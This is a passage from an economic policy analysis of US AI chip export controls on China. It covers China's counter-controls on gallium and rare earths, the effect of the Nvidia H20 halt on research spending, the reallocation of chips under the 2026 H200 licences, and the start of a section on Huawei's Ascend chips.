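The difference arises mainly because the Chinese pool is much smaller, so losing half of it removes only a small part of the total. The effect outside China is smaller still because American labs cannot use everything Chinese labs learn. The leading bloc also gains little if American companies take over the chips that Chinese tenants leave behind, adding at most 0.5 units to its 6.

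The calculation treats every chip as equally valuable, which may be wrong if a few Chinese labs produce an unusually large share of the important new methods. A lab that found and published a major improvement once every few years could contribute more to the frontier than its share of compute implies, and national averages would not show the effect of losing that contribution.

### Chinese counter-controls

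Chinese retaliation could have a larger effect, because it could reduce chip production for everyone. China refines most of the world's gallium and most of its rare earths, a group of 17 metals that includes yttrium and cerium. AI chips consist mainly of silicon, but the factories that make them use rare-earth magnets in precise motors, yttrium coatings to protect the chambers where they etch silicon, and cerium compounds for polishing. Gallium goes into power electronics and radio chips.

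Beijing has built up its own system of export licences since 2023:

| Date | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and a claim to control foreign goods that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths |

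China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony in December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM, so the two were clearly connected. The April 2025 measure responded to American tariffs. The October 2025 package went furthest. It required individual review of exports used to make advanced logic and memory chips, and it copied the approach of the American foreign direct product rule. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October 2025, China suspended that package for a year and also suspended the December 2024 ban.

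China's first response to the November 2026 rule was a statement from the Ministry of Commerce. Tao reports that on 17 November the ministry said it firmly opposed the rule and accused the United States of interfering in normal trade and disrupting the global semiconductor supply chain.

Unlike a loss of Chinese research, an interruption in materials would delay the frontier regardless of how much American labs learn from Chinese ones. If a shortage stopped the world's production of AI chips for one month, and factories then resumed where they had left off but never made up the lost output, each later level of compute would arrive about a month late in both blocs. This delay would equal the 30 days in the extreme case above.

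Such a complete stop is unlikely. Factories hold stocks, many uses require only small quantities, and other countries can refine some of these materials if prices stay high for long enough. A stop would also damage China's own chip industry, which still depends on foreign equipment containing these materials. The chip controls account for only part of the risk, because Beijing has used the same licences in tariff disputes and would probably do so again even if Washington sold it every chip it wanted.

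## The 2025 halt to Nvidia's H20 sales: lost revenue and chip research

Even without Chinese retaliation, the controls could slow chip progress for everyone if lost sales to China lead Nvidia to do less research. Until 2025, Chinese companies provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue.

The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay below the 2023 thresholds, is a good test of this argument. The US government abruptly stopped its sale to China in April 2025, and Nvidia's accounts show what happened to revenue and research afterwards.

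### What the halt cost

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and supplier orders that had lost their value. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported a smaller charge of $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. This was still more than the $4.0 billion it spent on research and development in the same quarter.

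The lost sales were larger. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the licence requirement, but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8.0 billion in sales the following quarter. The actual and expected losses total about $10.5 billion, or roughly 10% of what Nvidia would otherwise have sold in those six months.

The US government granted some H20 licences in August 2025, but Nvidia sold only about $60 million worth of chips under them, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report. In February 2026, Nvidia received a licence for small amounts of the H200. By its next quarterly report, it had earned nothing from that licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reproduces the company's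 forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, which still assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China.

American policy therefore explains the lost sales of spring 2025 much better than those of 2026. After Washington issued licences, Beijing's resistance caused at least part of the missing revenue, and chips that Beijing would have refused anyway do not count as blocked by American controls. The two causes are hard to separate, because the halt itself may have strengthened Beijing's wish to do without a supplier that Washington can stop overnight.

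### China's share of Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of 2025. The yearly figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, and the quarterly ones from its report for the quarter ending in April 2026.

| Period | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
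| Fiscal 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.7 billion | $44.1 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | $81.6 billion | 6% |

These figures are only a rough guide to how many chips went to China. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia changed its method during fiscal 2026 and now assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer is headquartered, not where it ships the goods. A Chinese company's purchases for a site abroad therefore count as Chinese revenue, and a Taiwanese manufacturer's servers count as Taiwanese wherever they end up. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia shipped no data-centre chips of the H20's generation to China. The remaining $4.6 billion presumably came from other products, such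 as gaming graphics cards, and hardware for use elsewhere.

Revenue from Chinese customers fell by $5.4 billion between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. Revenue from everyone else rose by $91 billion.

The fall of $5.4 billion understates the loss, because Chinese sales would probably have grown too. Nvidia's executive pay targets provide a better estimate. The company automatically lowered them for fiscal 2026 after the H20 controls, and The Energy Mag reports that the highest revenue goal dropped from $190 billion to $160 billion. That $30 billion reduction is close to a year of losses at the $8 billion Nvidia expected to lose in the summer quarter of 2025. Actual revenue still exceeded the original goal by $26 billion, and the executives received the maximum payout.

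### How lost sales could lead to slower chips

Critics of the controls argue that lost sales reduce profit, lower profit reduces research, and less research means chip performance per dollar improves more slowly. Each step depends on an assumption that might not hold.

Losing H20 sales reduces Nvidia's profit only if it can't replace them with other sales. Finished H20s had few buyers outside China, so Nvidia took a charge on them. But it might use the factory capacity meant for later H20s to make chips for American customers.

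A fall in profit forces a company to cut research only if it is short of cash. Some critics therefore base their argument on market size instead. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells one million or ten million, so fewer designs are worth paying for in a smaller market. Even a very rich company might cut research for this reason, although the effect should be small if its other markets are growing quickly.

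For the lost revenue to slow AI progress, less research must also lead to worse AI chips. It may not, because a company that has to save money usually drops its least promising projects first, and these may have nothing to do with AI. Many improvements also come from other companies. TSMC develops the manufacturing processes that fit more transistors onto a chip, and memory makers develop new generations of HBM.

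Finally, the labs must be unable to avoid the slowdown. But they can buy from AMD, or use the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Nvidia could also give its customers far more performance per dollar without any new research, by lowering prices. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter to July, which means that its customers pay about four times what the products cost to make.

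### What happened to Nvidia's research budget

Nvidia's research spending rose after the halt. In the quarter to July 2025, when the company expected to lose $8 billion in H20 sales, it spent $4.3 billion on research, 8% more than in the quarter before. In May 2025, with the licence requirement already in force, Nvidia forecast that its operating expenses, most of which are for research, would grow by around 35% that fiscal year. They grew by 41%.

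| Period | Research spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | $12.9 billion | 9.9% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $18.5 billion | 8.6% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $4.3 billion | 9.2% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $7.1 billion | 7.3% |

In its latest results, for the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and operating expenses of $9.2 billion, up 57%. If research made up the same share of these expenses as in the previous quarter, Nvidia spent about $7.7 billion on it.

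Lost sales in China are unlikely to keep Nvidia from funding good research proposals, because it has plenty of money that it does not spend on research. It returned $26.0 billion to shareholders in the quarter to July 2026, 3.7 times its research budget, and another $28.1 billion the following quarter. In the quarter to April, it invested $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, some of which support AI developers that use its chips.

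Engineers and computers seem to be the scarcer inputs. Nvidia attributes the growth in its research spending in fiscal 2026 to a 29% increase in pay and benefits and a 79% increase in compute and infrastructure. It has also committed to $32.4 billion of future leases, mainly for data centres that support its research.

However, the budget might have grown even faster with Chinese sales. Between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, Nvidia's research spending rose by 6.5 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. At that rate, another $30 billion in sales would have added about $2 billion to research spending, so the halt would have reduced the budget by about 10%. This estimate is probably too high, because the AI boom raised both revenue and research spending in those years, and the 6.5 cents include research that Nvidia would have paid for anyway.

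### ITIF's estimate of a full break with China

The critics' most detailed numbers come from *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that recommends minimal controls. It estimates what all American semiconductor companies would lose if they could no longer sell anything to China.

ITIF bases its calculation on 2024, when American chip companies had $318 billion in revenue worldwide. China bought about $151 billion worth of chips that year, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them, or $77 billion. Under full decoupling, they would lose all of that revenue. ITIF assumes that they would keep spending 17.7% of their revenue on research, as they did in 2024, so research spending would fall 24%, from $56 billion to about $43 billion.

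ITIF repeats the calculation for smaller losses of Chinese revenue. In its mildest scenario, the United States bars sales only to the Chinese companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements, and American companies lose 10% of their Chinese revenue.

| Scenario | Revenue lost in the first year | Research lost in year 5 | Research lost in year 10 |
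|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List only | $7.7 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 25% decoupling | $19.2 billion | $3.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 50% decoupling | $38.4 billion | $7.6 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Full decoupling | $76.7 billion | $15.3 billion | $16.6 billion |

The result is close to an older Boston Consulting Group estimate, cited by ITIF, that put the loss from a technological decoupling at $12 billion, or 30% of research spending.

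ITIF presents full decoupling as hypothetical and acknowledges that the existing controls are much more limited. Logic chips, the category that includes AI processors, account for one third of the $77 billion. The rest includes $20 billion of memory chips and $10 billion of analogue chips. ITIF does not estimate how research spending affects chip performance.

The main weakness is that ITIF assumes the link between revenue and research instead of testing it. The think tank assumes that research spending stays a constant share of revenue, and calls this conservative because companies would normally cut that share when revenue declines. But Nvidia's accounts show that its research share fell while revenue soared, so each additional dollar of revenue added less to research than the average dollar did. Losing a dollar of revenue should therefore also reduce research by less than the average share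 implies.

ITIF's baseline is also out of date. Nvidia lost $30 billion a year in revenue on a single product, which is between the losses ITIF modeled for 25% and 50% decoupling of the entire American chip industry. In the model, a loss of this size reduces research spending by about $5 billion in the first year, but Nvidia's own research spending rose by $5.6 billion in fiscal 2026.

### Two studies of earlier controls

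In *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used company data to look for harm from the controls. He read transcripts of investor calls from the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock market index, to find out which controls had affected each one. He then compared research spending and patent filings in the two years before and two years after both the addition of the Chinese company Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019 and the chip controls of October 2022.

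After the Huawei listing, research spending rose by about 30% in both affected and unaffected companies. Patent filings rose by 21% in affected companies and 12% in unaffected ones. After October 2022, affected companies increased research spending by 68% and unaffected ones by 27%. Schumacher could not compare patents for this later period because patent offices publish applications only after about 18 months. He found no case after the Huawei listing in which managers told investors that the controls had reduced innovation.

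The 68% increase does not mean that export controls are good for research. The 2022 rules mostly affected companies that made AI chips or the machines to produce them, so these companies also gained most from the AI boom that began a few weeks later. Schumacher gives this explanation too, along with government subsidies, intact relationships with leading customers, and profits high enough to absorb losses. His method could have detected a fall in research budgets caused by the controls, but not whether a company that raised its budget by 68% would otherwise have raised it by 75%. He also picked the companies from the September 2024 index, which leaves out any that had done badly enough to drop out before then.

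An April 2024 study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found more damage. It covers American export controls in all industries since 1997 and tracks American suppliers after their Chinese customers became subject to controls. The suppliers' share prices fell relative to the market, and together they lost about $130 billion in market value. Their profitability and employment also fell, and banks lent them less. Many suppliers even broke off relations with Chinese customers that the controls did not target.

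The two studies are compatible because the New York economists measured financial harm, the first step in the critics' argument, and CSIS looked at whether research suffered as a result. A supplier whose bank lends less may well have to cut research, but Nvidia does not depend on bank loans. In September 2026, its board approved an additional $150 billion for share buybacks, more than the total loss the New York study found across all suppliers.

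Neither study includes the H20 halt. CSIS's second comparison ends in the autumn of 2024, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue has roughly tripled since then. Because of that growth, Nvidia now has a much larger financial cushion than the one behind the CSIS result, and the average supplier in the New York study is a poor guide to Nvidia, the company that matters most for AI compute.

### AMD and the makers of chip equipment

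Other American chip companies have smaller profits to absorb lost sales in China. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, earned about 24% of its revenue in China in 2024, a larger share than Nvidia did, and spent about a quarter of its revenue on research. The licence requirement of April 2025 also covered AMD's MI308 chip. AMD recorded a charge of about $800 million, which pushed it into an operating loss of $134 million in the second quarter of 2025. It still spent about 20% more on research in that quarter than a year earlier. AMD's record is in some ways stronger evidence than Nvidia's, because AMD kept increasing its research budget without huge profits to draw on.

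The companies that make machines for chip factories depend on China even more. In their 2024 financial years, Applied Materials earned 37% of its revenue there, Lam Research 42% and KLA 43%. If anything, the 2022 controls had raised these shares, because Chinese factories bought large numbers of the older machines that remained legal, partly to build up stocks. The shares fell to between 30% and 34% in the companies' 2025 financial years, while all three increased research spending.

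A total ban on equipment sales would be more serious. The three companies together spend about $7 billion a year on research, roughly what Nvidia spent in the single quarter to July 2026. If they lost a third of their revenue and cut research in proportion, as ITIF assumes, their research spending would fall by about $2.3 billion a year. Nvidia could not make up for this by spending more, since it doesn't design machines that etch silicon or inspect wafers. The cuts would affect every chip designer, including Google and Amazon, although the effects would take years to show up in finished chips. The cuts would be smaller if TSMC and the memory makers kept ordering more machines to meet demand for AI.

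### The effect in days

The effect of the H20 halt on frontier AI progress depends on how much research Nvidia gave up, how much that research would have improved chip performance, and how long new chips take to reach customers.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that any cut was small. Three cases cover the plausible range and more:

- A cut of 2% fits a company that exceeded its own spending forecast after the halt and returns several times its research budget to shareholders.
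- A cut of 10% follows from applying the 6.5 cents per dollar to $30 billion of lost sales.
- A cut of 24% is ITIF's result for full decoupling, applied to AI chips.

How strongly chip performance responds to research is an assumption. A response of 0.5 means that a 10% cut in research slows the rate of improvement by 5%, because the company drops its weakest projects first. With a response of 1, the same cut would slow the rate by 10%.

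As Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubles every 1.43 years, which is a factor of 1.62 a year. If improvement slows by 5%, doubling takes 1.51 years and the yearly factor falls to 1.585. With spending on chips unchanged, the growth of total compute then falls from 2.5-fold a year to about 2.44-fold. The frontier loses

ln(2.5 / 2.44) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.027 years,

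or about 10 days, for each year in which chips improve at the slower rate.

Nvidia introduces a new generation of chips every year, but its engineers work on each one for several years. The Vera Rubin systems it began shipping in the autumn of 2026 were therefore well advanced when the halt began. The table uses an assumed lag of two years, so slower improvement starts in April 2027. This lag is fairly short, which makes the total delay larger.

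| Cut in research | Response | Delay added each year | Total delay by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 2 days | 7 days |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 days | 36 days |
| 24% | 1 | 46 days | 173 days |

The first row is the most plausible, and the delay so far is practically zero. The last row would matter a great deal, but it assumes no diminishing returns and a cut in research that Nvidia's accounts give no evidence of.

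Even the smaller numbers are probably too high. They are based on the assumptions that all AI compute comes from Nvidia and that all improvement depends on Nvidia's research. They also use the growth in speed per chip, but performance per dollar improves more slowly because newer chips cost more. Leaving out AMD and the equipment makers, whose research budgets are smaller but harder to replace, makes the estimate lower than it would otherwise be.

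A collapse in AI spending would make the loss of Chinese revenue harm Nvidia more, but the company could still pay for its research. If its revenue halved, it would fall to about $57 billion a quarter, the level of autumn 2025, when Nvidia made a quarterly operating profit of $36 billion after paying for research.

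## The 2026 H200 licences: who gets the chips China cannot buy

Nvidia could absorb its losses in China partly because other customers were waiting for its chips. If those customers get the chips that Chinese companies can't buy, the controls increase the leading bloc's compute as well as reducing China's. The reallocation share *r* measures this gain. The best public evidence on *r* comes from the H200 licences, because the US government allowed Nvidia to sell the chip to China only if the sales did not reduce American supply.

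### The terms of the licences

The January 2026 rule, which put President Trump's December announcement into effect, covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is multiplied by 8 to give a total processing performance of about 15,800. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000 and remains off limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new product to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H800 and the H20.

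For each product, a company may ship to China and Macau no more than half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The most detailed study of the licences is *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls. It estimates that the cap allows between 787,500 and about a million H200s. A million would give Chinese labs about four times as much compute as all the chips Chinese factories could make in 2026. The cap rises with American sales, but American customers now buy few H200s.

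TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but an independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from each shipment before it goes to China. The chips therefore pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% import tariff on them, according to AsiaOne.

The condition on American supply protects orders for all of the exporter's advanced chips, not only H200s, but the rule does not specify how officials should check compliance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressured staff to speed up approvals. If he did, officials seem unlikely to check American supply strictly.

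### From two million orders to a stockpile in Hong Kong

By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, with about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock and started making more. According to IFP, Nvidia had produced about 250,000 by early March, when it reportedly stopped because Beijing had not approved the imports. It moved the factory capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips. A few weeks later, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said H200 production would restart.

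By May, Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). That month, Chinese officials told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, reportedly fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for inference.

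The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American licence is understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that this means keeping them in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

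In early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia announced the halt to shipments on 17 November. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. She did not explain the halt.

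At the reported price of $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 H200s. That sum is about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the same quarter. The stockpile in Hong Kong is far larger than 89,000 chips, so Nvidia or its intermediaries may still own much of it.

Beijing's policy kept imports low even though Chinese companies wanted more H200s. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or more than $100,000 per chip. That was about three times the price a year earlier.

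### Three inputs that every AI chip needs

A finished AI chip combines a processor with several stacks of HBM, the memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC prints the processors on thin silicon discs called logic wafers. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a base with very fine wiring. Almost all leading American AI chips use a TSMC packaging technology called CoWoS.

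The scarcest of these inputs determines how many chips the industry can finish. If it has wafers and packaging for 120 chips but memory for only 100, it can finish 100. Sending one more H200 to China then leaves less for other buyers, even though there are wafers to spare.

How quickly the other buyer loses supply depends on which parts and production lines the two chips share. The H200 and the B200 use identical memory stacks, so Nvidia can move stacks from one product to the other on its own. Vera Rubin uses newer memory, HBM4. SK Hynix and Micron, which together have almost 80% of the HBM market, make the layers for both types with the same process, but they plan production many months ahead. TSMC makes the H200's processors on 4-nanometre lines and Vera Rubin's on more advanced 3-nanometre lines. About 85% to 90% of the tools are the same, so TSMC can convert a line, but this takes time.

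Wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging were all in short supply in early 2026. TSMC's chief executive had said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times what the company could make, and some customers reportedly offered double the normal price. All three HBM makers had sold their output for the year. Micron could meet only half to two thirds of the demand for its memory. Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's expected packaging output for 2026, and Google reportedly could not get all the packaging it had asked for.

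### IFP's test for diversion

IFP treats new production for China as a loss to American customers if three conditions hold:

- Chinese and American orders compete for at least one input.
- That input is in short supply.
- Without the Chinese order, the input would have gone into chips for American customers.

The shared inputs and the shortages satisfy the first two conditions. For the third, IFP notes that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all reported more demand than they could serve. Its best evidence is that Nvidia switched capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin in March, as soon as the Chinese orders stalled. That evidence rests on press reports. Nvidia might also have stopped production simply because it didn't want more unsold H200s, but it still had American orders to fill with the freed capacity.

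IFP acknowledges that its case is much weaker for the existing stock. Worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, because customers had moved to Blackwell. While 700,000 H200s sat in stock, Nvidia had unfilled orders for 3.6 million Blackwell chips.

Older chips were still useful once installed. The median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, when it would normally fall. American customers might therefore have bought more H200s at a lower price. The Chinese price of $27,000 was below the online market price of $30,000 to $34,000, but some large customers reportedly paid $17,000 to $19,000.

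IFP argues that selling H200s to China from stock diverts chips from American buyers if even one American customer would pay the Chinese price. That may be a sensible reading of a rule against any delay to American orders. But the pace of frontier AI progress depends on how many chips are diverted, and one customer who wants a few hundred H200s does not affect it.

### What 100,000 H200s cost American buyers

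Each H200 needs six stacks of memory, and each B200 needs eight of the same kind. If the memory supply is fixed, 100,000 H200s use 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 B200s.

The B200 makes better use of this memory because it performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. For each H200 that China receives, American buyers lose three quarters of a B200:

0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations per second

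China gains 1,979 trillion, so the American loss is about 1.7 times as large. If the United States blocks the sale, the leading bloc gains 1.7 units of compute for each unit it keeps from China, so the reallocation share *r* is 1.7.

An *r* above 1 means that blocking the sale increases the world's total compute, so the frontier speeds up regardless of how much American labs learn from Chinese ones. Even if a unit of Chinese compute were as useful to American research as a unit of American compute (*s* = 1), and China replaced none of the lost chips (*d* = 0), research input would still rise by 0.7 units for each unit blocked.

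The ratio *r* is 1.7 only if memory is the scarcest input. The B200 contains two large processors and the H200 only one of similar size, so the silicon for 100,000 H200s yields 50,000 B200s. If logic wafers are scarcest, *r* is therefore about 1.1. The ratio is also lower when measured in memory bandwidth, which is often the better measure for running large models. The H200 reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second and the B200 at 8, so with a fixed memory supply American buyers lose 1.25 times the bandwidth that China gains.

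The ratio would be higher for other American chips. IFP estimates that each H200 displaces almost twice its own performance in AMD MI355X or Amazon Trainium3 chips, or about 2.6 times in Microsoft Maia 200s. These ratios are rougher because the companies quote performance in slightly different number formats.

### Why the true number may be lower

Nvidia said in December 2025 that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers. This is plausible for chips it already had in stock. For new chips, it is hard to reconcile with the shortages, unless Nvidia only meant that it would deliver existing American orders on time, which it could do while turning away additional orders. When BIS announced the rule, Kessler, who heads the bureau, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which concerns market share rather than the number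 of chips available to American labs.

The unsold stock weakens the case for a high *r* much more. Blocking the sale of an H200 that no American customer wants leaves the chip in a warehouse and frees no memory, wafers or packaging, so *r* is 0.

The stockpile in Hong Kong is an even worse outcome for the frontier. If it includes the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026, those chips may have used up enough memory for 187,500 B200s without providing compute to either bloc. Either an outright American ban or Chinese approval would have avoided this loss, though approval would have sent the compute to China.

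A shortage of electricity or data-centre space can also keep extra chips from being useful. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked power and finished buildings. Where such shortages are the main constraint, another 75,000 B200s would sit in storage or replace older chips. They would need about 75 megawatts, slightly more than the 100,000 H200s, not counting cooling and other equipment. Power shortages also help explain the unsold H200s, because they give American companies a reason to avoid chips that do less work per watt.

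When Nvidia makes fewer H200s for China, some of the freed inputs go into products other than American AI chips. If Nvidia makes H200s with capacity it has already booked, it has to make fewer of its newer chips. But if it books additional capacity, less might be left for Google's AI chips or Apple's iPhones. Chinese customers can also switch to other Nvidia products. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the controls allow. Nvidia's RTX Pro cards normally use ordinary graphics memory, so they don't take HBM from AI chips, but they do need logic wafers.

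Defenders of the sales can also argue that Chinese demand would persuade TSMC and the memory makers to expand, and would pay for the new factories. Eventually, sales to China would not reduce the supply for American buyers. This could not have happened in 2026, because SK Hynix and Micron did not expect their new HBM factories to start mass production before 2027.

H200 orders also seem unlikely to persuade anyone to build a factory. Two million H200s at $27,000 each would bring in $54 billion, about half of Nvidia's current quarterly data-centre revenue. A factory needs customers for many years, but in 2026 Beijing and then Nvidia stopped the H200 trade within months. The argument that Chinese demand would lead to more capacity is much stronger for the controls as a whole. If Chinese companies had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips since 2022, suppliers could have planned for a large,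 steady Chinese market and would probably have built more capacity. The controls may therefore have caused part of today's shortage by discouraging investment.

### How *r* falls towards zero

These objections suggest a simple formula for newly made chips:

*r* = *k* × (1 − *e*) × *u*

Here *k* is the exchange rate between the two chips, which is 1.7 for the H200 and B200 if memory is the scarcest input. Suppliers meet a fraction *e* of the Chinese order by expanding production. They meet the rest with inputs diverted from other customers, and *u* is the fraction of those inputs that would otherwise become working AI chips in the leading bloc. The middle rows of the table use illustrative values.

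| Situation | *k* | *e* | *u* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory supply, all of it goes to B200s | 1.7 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Severe shortage, some inputs go elsewhere | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Mild shortage, factories mostly expand | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| No shortage | 1.7 | 1 | any | 0 |

An earlier study, IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), also compares fixed and flexible supply. In one scenario, China smuggles 4% of the AI chips that American companies planned to make in 2026. The United States obtains 11.7 times as much new compute as China that year if factories replace the smuggled chips, and 11.2 times as much if they can't. China has the same number of chips in both cases, so the difference comes from American compute.

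### Whether chips are still scarce at the end of 2026

Recent evidence points to a continuing shortage, but it is less direct than the evidence from the start of the year. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* lists $279 billion in commitments for supply and capacity at the end of July 2026, including $88 billion for fiscal 2029. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that commitments had reached $390 billion a quarter later and that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy. Companies rarely sign such large contracts years ahead if they expect plenty of spare capacity, and rising costs are consistent with a component shortage.

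Demand is still growing quickly. Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%, and its supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). These long agreements also give suppliers a reason to expand, which suggests that *e* will rise over the next few years.

The fall in the B300's rental price in November is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, because Chinese tenants leaving could have lowered the price even if the supply of new chips had not improved.

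The comparison with the B200 is becoming less relevant, however, because Nvidia is moving production to Vera Rubin, which brought in $20 billion in the October quarter. As it does, fewer of its chips use the same memory stacks as the H200. New H200s would then compete with Vera Rubin mainly for machinery that suppliers have to convert. American buyers would lose chips faster than the B200, which raises *k*, but the losses would come later and their number would be harder to predict.

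### The effect in days

If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 grow 2.5-fold, the total will reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. The leading bloc would hold about 43 million of these if it has six times as many as China, as Rhodium Group's ratio suggests. One H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because both chips do arithmetic at the same speed.

If *r* is 1.7, blocking a million newly made H200s gives the leading bloc another 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 4% more compute, so the bloc reaches each level of compute about 15 days sooner.

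| H200s blocked | Where the number comes from | Gain if *r* = 1.7 | Gain if *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89,000 | Approximate sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 | 1 day | Less than 1 day |
| 200,000 | Upper limit of the purchases Beijing reportedly considered | 3 days | 1 day |
| 1 million | Highest estimate of what the American cap allows | 15 days | 6 days |
| 2 million | Chinese orders in January 2026 | 30 days | 13 days |

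The row for 200,000 chips fits the events of 2026 best, because Beijing would have turned away any more. Refusing every H200 licence would therefore have brought American progress forward by at most three days, and by less if many of the chips came from existing stock.

The controls as a whole keep far more compute from China than the H200 decision did. Without them, Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's newest chips like everyone else. The exchange rate *k* would then be about 1, so blocking the sales would move compute from China to other buyers without raising the world total.

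IFP's 2025 study assumes that China would buy 26% of Nvidia's AI chips if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, which is half of a Blackwell B300 at about half the price. That would be 16% of all American AI chips by revenue. For a rough estimate, suppose China had bought this share for long enough to hold 16% of the installed chips too. Out of every 100 chips, the leading bloc would have 84 without the controls and up to 100 with them. The extra chips would bring its progress forward by about 69 days if *r* is 1, 29 days if *r* is 0.4, and 8 days if *r* is 0.1.

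The lower values are more plausible over several years, since suppliers would have had time to build for the Chinese market. The 16% figure is probably too high for the chips installed today as well, because Chinese companies bought large numbers of A800s, H800s and H20s before the rules restricted them, and smuggled or rented other chips. A gain of one to four weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate for the leading bloc, before subtracting whatever American labs would have learned from the research China could have done with the chips it didn't get.

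## Huawei's Ascend chips: China's duplicate chip industry

Chinese companies are trying to replace the chips they can't buy abroad with their own, and the replacement share *d* measures how far they succeed. To make these chips, China is building its own version of an industry that already exists in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Much of the work repeats what others have done, but it also gives the world more chip factories.

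### What China is rebuilding

Huawei, best known for phones and telecoms equipment, designs the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI chip production, measured in computing power. Its competitors include Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which are supposed to match Nvidia's H20.

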